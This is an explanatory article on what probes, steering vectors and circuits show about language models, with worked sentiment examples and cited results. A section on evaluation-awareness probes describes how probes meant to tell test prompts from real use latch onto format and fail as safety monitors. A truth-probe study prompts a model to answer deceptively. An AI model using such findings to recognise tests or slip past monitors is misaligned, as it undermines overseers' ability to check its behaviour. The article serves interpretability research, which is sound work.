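# What probes, steering vectors and circuits each show about a language model

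## Three questions about what happens inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Developers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. The procedure sets millions or billions of numerical weights, and researchers have to find out afterwards what those weights do.

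Researchers widely use three methods to study what happens inside a language model. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the network's internal activity. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to that activity while the model runs to change its output. A circuit is a subset of the model's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Papers often describe all three kinds of result in the same words (a layer "encodes" sentiment, a model "represents" honesty), although the experiments support different conclusions.

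### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for much of this work, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96.

At every token position, the model has a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself.

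A layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions: a head reads from the residual stream at some tokens and writes to it at another. The second is an MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron), which applies the same non-linear transformation at each position separately. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it,

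$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The model then converts these scores into probabilities. This description omits a normalisation step that rescales the vector.

An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token position while processing an input. In the residual stream, this list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which makes all three methods practical. A classifier can read the shared vector at any depth, and an experimenter can add to it just as a layer would. Because the vector is a sum of contributions from separate heads and MLP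 blocks, an experimenter can also remove those contributions one at a time.

An activation $h$ with $d$ entries is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector $\phi$ in that space. The dot product $\phi^\top h$ measures the activation along the direction, and replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha\phi$ moves it along the direction with strength $\alpha$. Researchers study directions, not just single entries, because the individual axes of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior.

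The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction of this kind, so measuring along the direction detects the concept and moving along it changes the related behaviour. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version, that some concepts work this way, but substantial evidence against a strong version, that all of them do.

### One film review, three questions

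Suppose a 24-layer model reads a short film review and then has to complete the sentence "This movie is". Its verdict is positive if it gives "great" a higher probability than "terrible". Layer 12 sits halfway up the stack. One can ask:

1. Can a classifier read the review's sentiment from layer 12?
2. Does changing the activations at layer 12 change the verdict?
3. Which parts of the model compute the verdict, and how?

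Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied versions of all three questions in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They wrote template reviews of the form "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", with matching positive versions, and used five techniques to find a sentiment direction from the adjectives. The five directions were similar, with cosine similarities from 0.73 to 0.99, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random direction.

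To test whether the direction could be used to read sentiment, they took words from ordinary web text that lay at its extremes in GPT-2 small's first layer. The direction separated positive words from negative ones with 78% to 89% accuracy, depending on the technique. GPT-4 supplied the reference labels, which humans checked only cursorily.

To answer the second question, the researchers ran the model on a positive and a negative review and, at a single layer, swapped only the part of the activation along the sentiment direction. In Pythia-1.4b, an open 1.4-billion-parameter model, swapping along the most effective direction flipped the model's sentiment prediction for every template review and for 53.5% of phrases from real reviews. Swapping along a random direction flipped almost none in either case.

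On the third question, Tigges and colleagues identified nine of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small as part of the circuit. Some of these heads pick up the sentiment of the adjective and the verb and write it to the later word "movie", which has no sentiment of its own. Others then read from the positions of all three words and write to the final position, where the model predicts the next word. The researchers say they looked almost exclusively at attention heads and probably missed some of the circuitry.

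One likely gap is negation, since the template never contains phrases like "not bad". Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, copied activations between runs at each of GPT-2's 12 layers and found that the first four respond to sentiment words largely regardless of context, while the model integrates negation and sarcasm mostly in the last four. Hatua had expected this to happen in the middle layers. Tigges and colleagues suspect that MLP blocks, which their circuit mostly leaves out, play a large part in handling negation.

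The three questions call for three kinds of claim:

- A *decoding claim* is the claim that a classifier can predict a stated property from a model's activations on a stated set of inputs.
- An *intervention claim* is the claim that a stated change to a model's activations changes its output on a stated set of inputs.
- A *mechanistic claim* is the claim that named parts of a model and their interactions explain how it produces a behaviour; the claim is complete when it leaves out nothing that matters to the behaviour.

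The phrase "on a stated set of inputs" matters because the effect of an intervention can vary with the inputs. The same swap in the same model flipped 100% of verdicts on one set of reviews and about half on another, so the claim "changing this direction changes the verdict" can't be judged true or false without specifying the reviews.

Decoding a property from a layer also gives little evidence of where the model computes it. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports linear sentiment probes for four diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it left to right. The probes were already right 81% to 89% of the time at layer 0, and more than 97% of the time in the upper layers of the two larger models. Words such as "horrible" indicate much of the sentiment before the network has done much processing, so a successful probe at layer 12 might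 be detecting little more than the words themselves.

### What counts as mechanistic

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) find four uses of the word "mechanistic." The narrow technical sense covers research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network, and the broad technical sense covers any research that describes a network's internals. The two cultural senses refer to the output of a particular research community and to the interpretability of AI models in general. Some researchers want a stricter standard than any of these, one that requires a complete causal pathway from input to output.

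Barez and colleagues use "mechanistic" in a sense close to the narrow technical one. They call an analysis mechanistic if it works on a model's internals and uses interventions to establish cause and effect, so their definition includes steering.

From here on, a claim is mechanistic only if it names parts and explains how their interactions produce the behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, take a similar definition from the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon. The parts need not be attention heads. Williams and colleagues argue that no single way of dividing up a network is correct, and that the best choice depends on what the explanation is for. By this definition, the nine-head account of film reviews is a mechanistic claim, though an incomplete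 one. The finding that a certain vector flips the verdict is not mechanistic, because it doesn't explain what the rest of the model does with the vector.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes as seeing, doing and imagining. The first level includes questions such as what a doctor can learn about a disease from a symptom. The second includes whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. The third covers how a past event would have gone if someone had acted differently.

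Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the levels to interpretability. Their main rule is that evidence from one level does not justify a claim at the next. Carried over to the film review, their scheme looks like this:

| Level | Question | What the evidence supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do layer-12 activations predict sentiment? | A classifier can decode sentiment from layer 12 | The model represents sentiment there, or layer 12 computes it |
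| Intervention | Does overwriting layer-12 activations change verdicts? | This change shifts verdicts under the tested conditions | This is *the* mechanism, or the effect carries over to other kinds of review |
| Counterfactual | For this one review, would a different layer-12 activation have changed the verdict? | On this run, it would have | The same holds for other reviews, or layer 12 encodes sentiment |

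A result at the first level doesn't establish the second, because a probe may detect something that only correlates with its target. Suppose most of the negative reviews in a dataset are about horror films. A probe for negative reviews could then score well by detecting horror, though the model might never use that information to judge a review. Only changing the activations can show whether it does.

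The third level is more contentious. Joshi and colleagues hold that swapping activations alone does not reach it, because a counterfactual also requires a model of what stays fixed while one thing changes. This seems too strict for a transformer that always outputs its most probable token. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) notes that everyone in the debate agrees that running a deterministic model on a different prompt shows what it would have output for that prompt. The layers above layer 12 are also a deterministic function, so rerunning the same review with a different layer-12 activation should show what the model would have output for that review if the activation had been different.

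The real dispute is about randomness, because chatbots usually sample the next token instead of always taking the top one. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, model sampling as adding random noise $U(w)$ to the score $s(w)$ of each token $w$ and picking the highest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_w \,[\,s(w) + U(w)\,].$$

On their account, to find out how a particular text would have read after an intervention, one infers noise consistent with the text the model actually produced, then runs the altered model with that same noise. A fresh run draws new noise, so it yields only an unrelated sample. Beckers replies that the noise is part of how sampling is implemented, and that a fresh run is a good counterfactual for a changed prompt. This argument does not apply to the film verdict, because it compares two probabilities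 and involves no sampling.

Probes give evidence at the level of association, and steering gives evidence at the level of intervention. Joshi and colleagues place circuit discovery at the intervention level too, rather than at the counterfactual level. Both kinds of experiment change something inside the model and measure the output. In steering, researchers add a vector, and to test a circuit, they remove or replace the contributions of particular heads. The mechanistic claim goes beyond the intervention claim by describing the parts and how they interact. Whether a tested circuit supports that description is a separate question from which level its evidence belongs to. A counterfactual result wouldn't supply the description either, since it covers a single run.

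Papers often word their claims more strongly than their evidence supports. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, compare the level of the method with the level of the wording for 186 claims from 50 papers. In 53.5% of cases, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. In 12.4% the gap was two levels, typically because the paper reported a probe result with a verb like "encodes". The 53.5% figure is rough, because seven language models that classified the same claims agreed only moderately, and it falls to 47% without conventional phrases such as "the circuit". It also measures wording, not whether the findings are right, since a researcher who writes "encodes" may mean only that a probe can read the property.

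## What a probe shows: information that can be read from activations

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a classifier can read sentiment from layer 12 of the film-review model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect reviews and label each one positive or negative.
2. Run every review through the model and save the layer-12 activation at a chosen token, often the last. The model's own weights stay fixed.
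3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the saved activation, using most of the reviews.
4. Measure how well the classifier does on the remaining reviews.

The usual classifier is linear. With two labels, it computes

$$p(\text{positive} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $h$ is the activation. Training sets the direction $w$ and the number $b$ to minimise the average of $-\log p(\text{correct label})$. With more than two labels, $w$ becomes a matrix with one row per label, and a softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Some researchers use an MLP probe instead, which adds one or more non-linear layers and can therefore pick up more complicated patterns.

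Researchers report the result as accuracy or as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Either number is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe for named entities that was right 93.5% of the time, but always guessing the most common label would have been right 86.1% of the time. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information from untrained networks with random weights.

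### When the probe does the learning

The standard checks on probes date from 2019 to 2021, when researchers mostly probed for grammar in models far smaller than today's. The earliest one tests for memorisation. An activation usually identifies the word the model is processing, so a flexible probe with enough data can memorise a label for each word. The probe will then score well even if the model doesn't represent the property being probed for.

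Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this directly. They probed ELMo, a pre-transformer language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, so that "cat" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Nothing about language predicts these tags, and a probe can learn them only by memorising. They defined

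$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The MLP probe was 0.1 points more accurate on real tags, but it could have reached most of its score by memorising.

The control can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that memorises.

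Limiting the probe's complexity is a related remedy. When Hewitt and Liang cut the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 points and accuracy barely changed. Training on fewer sentences also helped. Dropout, which randomly disables inputs during training, was then the most popular way to limit probes' complexity, but it did not reliably help.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) disputes the view that probes should be simple. It objects that control tasks are unlike language because they give a word such as "love" the same tag everywhere, although it can be a noun or a verb. It also argues for the most complex probe available, since that gives the best estimate of how much information an activation contains. This seems right for testing whether the information is present, but the answer to that question is nearly trivial because,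 as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes, a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property computable from the input. It is more useful to ask how easily a probe can extract the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of this effort, the length of the code needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations.

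Researchers still use control tasks, adapting them to the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

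### When the probe reads something else

Random labels don't help if the property is easy to decode but isn't the one the researcher had in mind, as with the earlier hypothetical probe that detected horror films instead of negative reviews.

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B 750 questions from three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means choosing the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the source benchmark necessarily scored 100% too, because the two labels were equivalent. The researchers then subtracted everything in the activations that they could linearly predict from the benchmark, the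 number of answer options and the response length. Accuracy at identifying the type of reasoning fell to about 33.5%, which is chance.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation came entirely from format, but their experiment can't show this. Each benchmark matched one type of reasoning, so subtracting the benchmark also subtracted the label, and accuracy would have collapsed whatever information the probe used. The safer conclusion is that this dataset can't show whether the separation came from format or from type of reasoning, which is enough to undermine the original 100% accuracy result.

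A better design varies the two properties separately. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) does this for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and casual user prompts, so format and purpose vary together. Devbunova added casual prompts from an evaluation dataset and real user prompts rewritten as benchmark questions, and ran all four groups through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of each group that a layer-24 probe labelled "evaluation".

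| Prompts | Probe trained the usual way | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual prompts from an evaluation dataset | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual user prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the layout of a benchmark. It still classified almost all user prompts as ordinary use after they were rewritten in an academic tone with their layout unchanged.

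Training on all four groups fixed the problem within those groups, and Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned to recognise the evaluation context itself. Results on other data leave some doubt about that conclusion.

Both probes labelled all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections written to test models' safety, as ordinary use. Devbunova warns against treating such probes as general-purpose safety monitors. Every user prompt in the training data came from ShareGPT, so the second probe may have found another shortcut. Either way, it failed under distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a method was tested on and those it is used on. Held-out data from the training collections can't reveal this kind of failure, because a shortcut that works in training works there too.

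### Removing what the probe found

Even a probe that reads the right property leaves open whether the model uses it. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes the information and checks whether behaviour changes. For a single probe direction $w$, the removal is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

which leaves nothing along $w$. Other directions may still carry the property, so the procedure trains a new probe on what remains, removes its directions too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing the commonest label.

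Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts words from the context on both sides. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
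| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes could detect where phrases start, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal, though six is a small sample. The damage has to be compared with a random control because removing many directions does harm whatever they encode. Removing the 45-tag information took out 585 directions, and removing 585 random directions would have reduced BERT's accuracy by more than a third.

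The result for phrases does not prove that BERT ignores them. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use information about phrases in earlier layers. Barez and colleagues add that a model may hold redundant copies of information, or reach the same output by another route.

An intervention built from a probe has to be complete, so that it fully removes or changes the target property, and selective, so that it leaves other properties alone. (Hewitt and Liang use "selective" in a different sense.) If an incomplete intervention has no effect, the model may still be using what remains of the property. A large effect from an unselective intervention may be due to damage to something else.

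Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both qualities in BERT. Their sentences resembled "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy" and not with "keys". An intervention on the subject's number should change what a probe reads about "boy" and leave what it reads about "keys" alone. To check this, they trained separate validation probes on data that the intervention had not used. If $\hat{P}$ is a validation probe's prediction after the intervention and $P^*$ is the prediction that a perfect intervention would produce, then for a switch from singular to plural

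$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*),$$

where $\delta$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Selectivity similarly compares predictions about the other noun before and after. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an intervention needs both to do well.

In BERT's last layer, the removal procedure from amnesic probing scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. AlterRep, which uses the same linear classifiers to push the activation towards the opposite value, scored 1.00 and 0.72. Non-linear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, but no method was reliable in every layer.

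The low score for removal may partly reflect how it was measured. Every English subject is either singular or plural, so the validation probes were not trained on any activations without grammatical number, and Canby and colleagues think this may explain the probes' poor readings. Still, swapping one value for another seems to be the better test where it is possible, and a null result from removal, like the one for phrases, deserves less weight than a positive one.

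### Decodable without effect, and the reverse

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares probing with activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures the effect. The researchers trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count one to ten black shapes on a plain background, which it did perfectly. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the patches and supplies the final answer.

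Huang and Chang ran a model on an image with two objects, A and B, and on a copy without B. When they copied A's middle-layer activation from the two-object run into the one-object run, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. Copying in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1. Since A is the same in both images, its activation must contain something about the rest of the image, yet linear probes recovered the count poorly from object patches in these layers. In the last layers, probes recovered the count from object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying their activations between runs had no effect. Probes could also recover the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but copying its activation changed the answer only in the final layers.

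An activation affects the answer only if a later part of the model uses it. Once the CLS token has collected the count, the copies left in the object patches don't affect the answer. After the last layer they can't, because the model computes the answer from CLS alone. In the middle layers, the patches may still be writing to CLS and overwriting whatever the experimenter puts there. Huang and Chang offer this account as preliminary.

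The finding that some activations affect the answer but decode poorly is less clear-cut, because the probe had to name one of ten counts while patching only had to change the answer. In one test, copying a single object's activation from a four-object image into a run on a one-object image raised the answer to 2, not 4. The middle layers may contain a rough signal, such as "there are more objects", which is enough to shift the answer but not to identify the count. The probes were also trained on only 750 images. The study used one small model, synthetic pictures and 20 pairs of images for patching, so it shows that probing and patching can give different results, but not how often they do in language models.

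At least one half of the mismatch appears in language models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials in which a model chose the wrong answer from a set of candidates.

In one setting reported in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, a linear probe on the final layer picked out the right answer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

### A truth probe taken apart

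In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of one existing truth probe. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, 1,600 factual statements with instructions to answer deceptively, and recorded its activations at layer 20. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

The researchers split the probe's direction using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few active components from a large learned set. Each component, or feature, has a direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$, which gives

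$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i \,(w^\top d_i).$$

They ranked the 16,384 features in two ways. One ranking used $|w^\top d_i|$, the feature's alignment with the probe. The other used how much a small change in $f_i$ would change the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

The next test was ablation, which subtracted the chosen features from the activation. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model gave valid True or False answers throughout.

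The 27% figure makes the contrast look larger than it usually was. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, still more than the 8.5% flipped by the probe-only features.

Nor was the probe as a whole irrelevant to behaviour. Removing its entire direction flipped 18% of answers. What failed was the attempt to identify the important features from the probe's weights alone. When the researchers also considered how strongly each feature was active, 16 features chosen for their contribution to the probe's score flipped 17.6%, more than the 16 shared features did. (Whether the best direction for reading a concept is also the best for changing it is a separate problem.)

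The flips do not amount to control over honesty either. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from True to False, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The shared features apparently push the model towards answering "True", whether or not it is correct. The study covers one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task. The autoencoder also reproduces the activations imperfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the originals.

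### What good and failed probes support

A good result on held-out inputs, compared with a suitable control, supports the claim that this kind of probe can predict the property from that layer and token position on inputs like the ones tested. That can be enough for a monitor that only has to flag cases, provided the inputs stay similar. It can also justify comparing layers or choosing where to intervene next. It does not establish that the model uses the property, that the layer computes it, or that the probe will work on text with a different format.

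Failed probes are harder to interpret. The best-known example comes from a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that linear probes read the board poorly while non-linear ones read it well, and that changing the board state found by the non-linear probes could change the model's moves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) shows that the linear probes failed because of their labels. They classified each square as black, white or empty, but the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes worked when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty". In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the accuracy of such probes ranged from 90.8% to 99.5% across the layers.

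Linear probes can miss information in a non-linear form. Elazar and colleagues' claim that a model cannot be using information if a probe for it does no better than chance is therefore too strong for linear probes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes ten combinations of model and task in which a vector could steer the model towards the task, although a standard method of reading activations through the output vocabulary found nothing. A small MLP probe recovered the information in five of them, but none of the decoders tried recovered it in the other five. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probes for the letters in a word, also cautions that failure at one token does not rule out the information at another.

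A probe may also find nothing because it had too little data to detect a signal of the expected size. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) proposes a detectability threshold for checking this. Above such a threshold, a failed linear probe is good evidence that the activations at that layer and position contain no linearly readable signal of that size for those labels and inputs. It does not rule out a weaker or non-linear signal, or the same information under different labels or elsewhere in the model.

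## What steering shows: an effect of changing activations along a direction

A probe leaves a model's activations as they are, so it can't show what would happen if they were different. Steering changes them. To build a sentiment vector for layer 12 of the film-review model, a researcher would:

1. Collect two sets of texts that differ in the property, here positive reviews $D^+$ and negative reviews $D^-$.
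2. Run both sets through the model and average the layer-12 activations in each.
3. Subtract one average from the other:
$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-} h(x).$$
4. Run the model on new reviews, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, and measure the output.

This difference in means is popular because it is simple. Other methods train $v$ by gradient descent to produce the desired output or use the direction of a sparse-autoencoder feature.

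Papers differ in where they add the vector and how they report its size. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) add it at one layer and only at the last token, while other researchers add it at every token or across several layers. Some rescale $v$ to length 1, and others state the strength as a fraction of the typical activation's length. The same $\alpha$ can therefore mean a small change to the activations in one paper and a large change in another.

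The baseline is an unsteered run on the same text. As in amnesic probing, researchers also need a random control, in this case a random vector of equal length. If the random vector moves the film verdict as much as $v$ does, the experiment has shown only that the model is fragile at that layer. Reversing the sign of $\alpha$ should also move the verdict the other way. It also helps to measure something the vector is not meant to change, such as fluency, because a model that can only repeat "great" would still be scored as giving a positive verdict.

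### Adding, removing and swapping

Researchers change an activation along a direction $v$ in three main ways. Suppose $v$ has length 1, and the activation's value along $v$ is 3 for a positive review and −2 for a negative one. The table shows how each operation changes the negative review's activation, where $h'$ is the positive review's activation.

| Operation | New activation | New value along $v$ | What it tests |
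|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | $h + \alpha v$, with $\alpha = 6$ | 4 | Whether a push along $v$ moves the verdict |
| Removing | $h - (v^\top h)\,v$ | 0 | Whether the verdict depends on the activation's value along $v$ |
| Swapping | $h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v$ | 3 | Whether the difference between the two reviews along $v$ can change one verdict into the other |

Adding took the value to 4, higher than in either review. Removing sets it to 0, which is a midpoint only if the model's values are centered near 0. Swapping uses a value that the model produced, which is another reason to prefer it to removal. But swapping combines the positive review's value along $v$ with the rest of the negative review's activation, and the model may never produce that combination by itself.

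### From "adding v changes the output" to "the model uses v"

Adding $v$ can make the model give good verdicts on bad reviews even if the model does not normally use $v$ to judge reviews. This can happen in several ways.

The vector may mix concepts, because a difference in means contains every average difference between the two sets of texts. The horror films that could skew a probe would also make $v$ partly a horror direction. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can separate them.

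Nor is the vector likely to be unique. The five techniques that Tigges and colleagues tried gave five similar sentiment directions, and the success of one doesn't make it the model's own. Inside GPT-2 small's MLP blocks, the problem is exact. Each block computes 3,072 internal values and multiplies them by a matrix $W$ that outputs 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the internal space therefore have no effect on the output. For any vector $u$ in those dimensions,

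$$W\big(h + \alpha(v+u)\big) = W(h + \alpha v),$$

so $v$ and $v + u$ are different steering vectors with identical effects.

Steering may also push activations outside their normal range. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, but think such edits can still be sound because every layer already adds to the residual stream. That seems reasonable for small changes. When they steered four models towards topics such as coffee and San Francisco, the text often became less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

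### Switching on an unused pathway

The most interesting failure is one in which the intervention works through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with one input $x$, three hidden values and one output $y$:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

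The value $h_1$ copies the input but has no effect on the output. The value $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

The direction $u = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves out $h_3$. If we run the network on 1 and replace the value along $u with the value from a run on 5, the hidden values change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5. The swap picked up the difference between the two inputs from $h_1$ but changed the output through $h_2$. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that $u$ carries the input.

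With plain addition, the experimenter chooses how the activations change, so adding a vector along $h_2$ alone would also change the output. Using a difference in means as the vector gives some protection, because a value that never varies contributes nothing to the difference. In this network, the resulting vector would point along $(1,0,1)$. Vectors trained for their effect on the output lack this protection. Even with a difference in means, a large $\alpha$ can put later layers into states they don't normally reach.

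Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the order of the names, that later heads read it, and that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent, to look for a direction along which swapping activations would make the model behave as if the names were in the other order. They searched both inside that MLP block and in the residual stream after layer 8.

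Each swap's effect is the percentage by which it reduced the average gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. At 100%, the two names score equally on average, and above that the wrong name scores higher on average.

| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in the gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block: direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP block: the same direction without the part that has no effect on the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
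| MLP block: all internal values | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the same direction without the part that the main name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: the whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the MLP block loses most of its effect when the part of it that can't affect anything by itself is removed. Swapping all of the block's activations moves the answer slightly the wrong way. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP block's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on anything the block has learned.

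The same pattern appeared for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. A swap in an MLP block could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but removing the disconnected part eliminated the effect. This may explain why a well-known method for editing facts also works in layers that don't seem to store them.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the natural variation in a model's activations will generally include parts that later weights don't pass on, so a direction that includes some of those parts is an ordinary result of how the network spreads information across many values.

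They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the three-value network, everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the signal. Removing the part of the $h_3$ direction that the output weights ignore leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a swap along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the swap formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. After rescaling, the swap gives 5. The corresponding part of the misleading direction $u$ also gives 5 when rescaled, so the toy network can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

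Their objections to the experiments are stronger. They think flipping 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% of these sentences right, looks like a failure to find anything. They also show that the gap can shrink a lot without changing the model's behaviour. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap halves but the model still gives the same answer. In the experiment on facts, the researchers trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the direction may do no more than return the other fact's answer.

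The last objection seems right, and it leaves the case for facts weak. It doesn't apply to the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates. They attribute the small number of flips to circuits often spreading a signal over several parts, and say that three parts with this much effect would change the answer.

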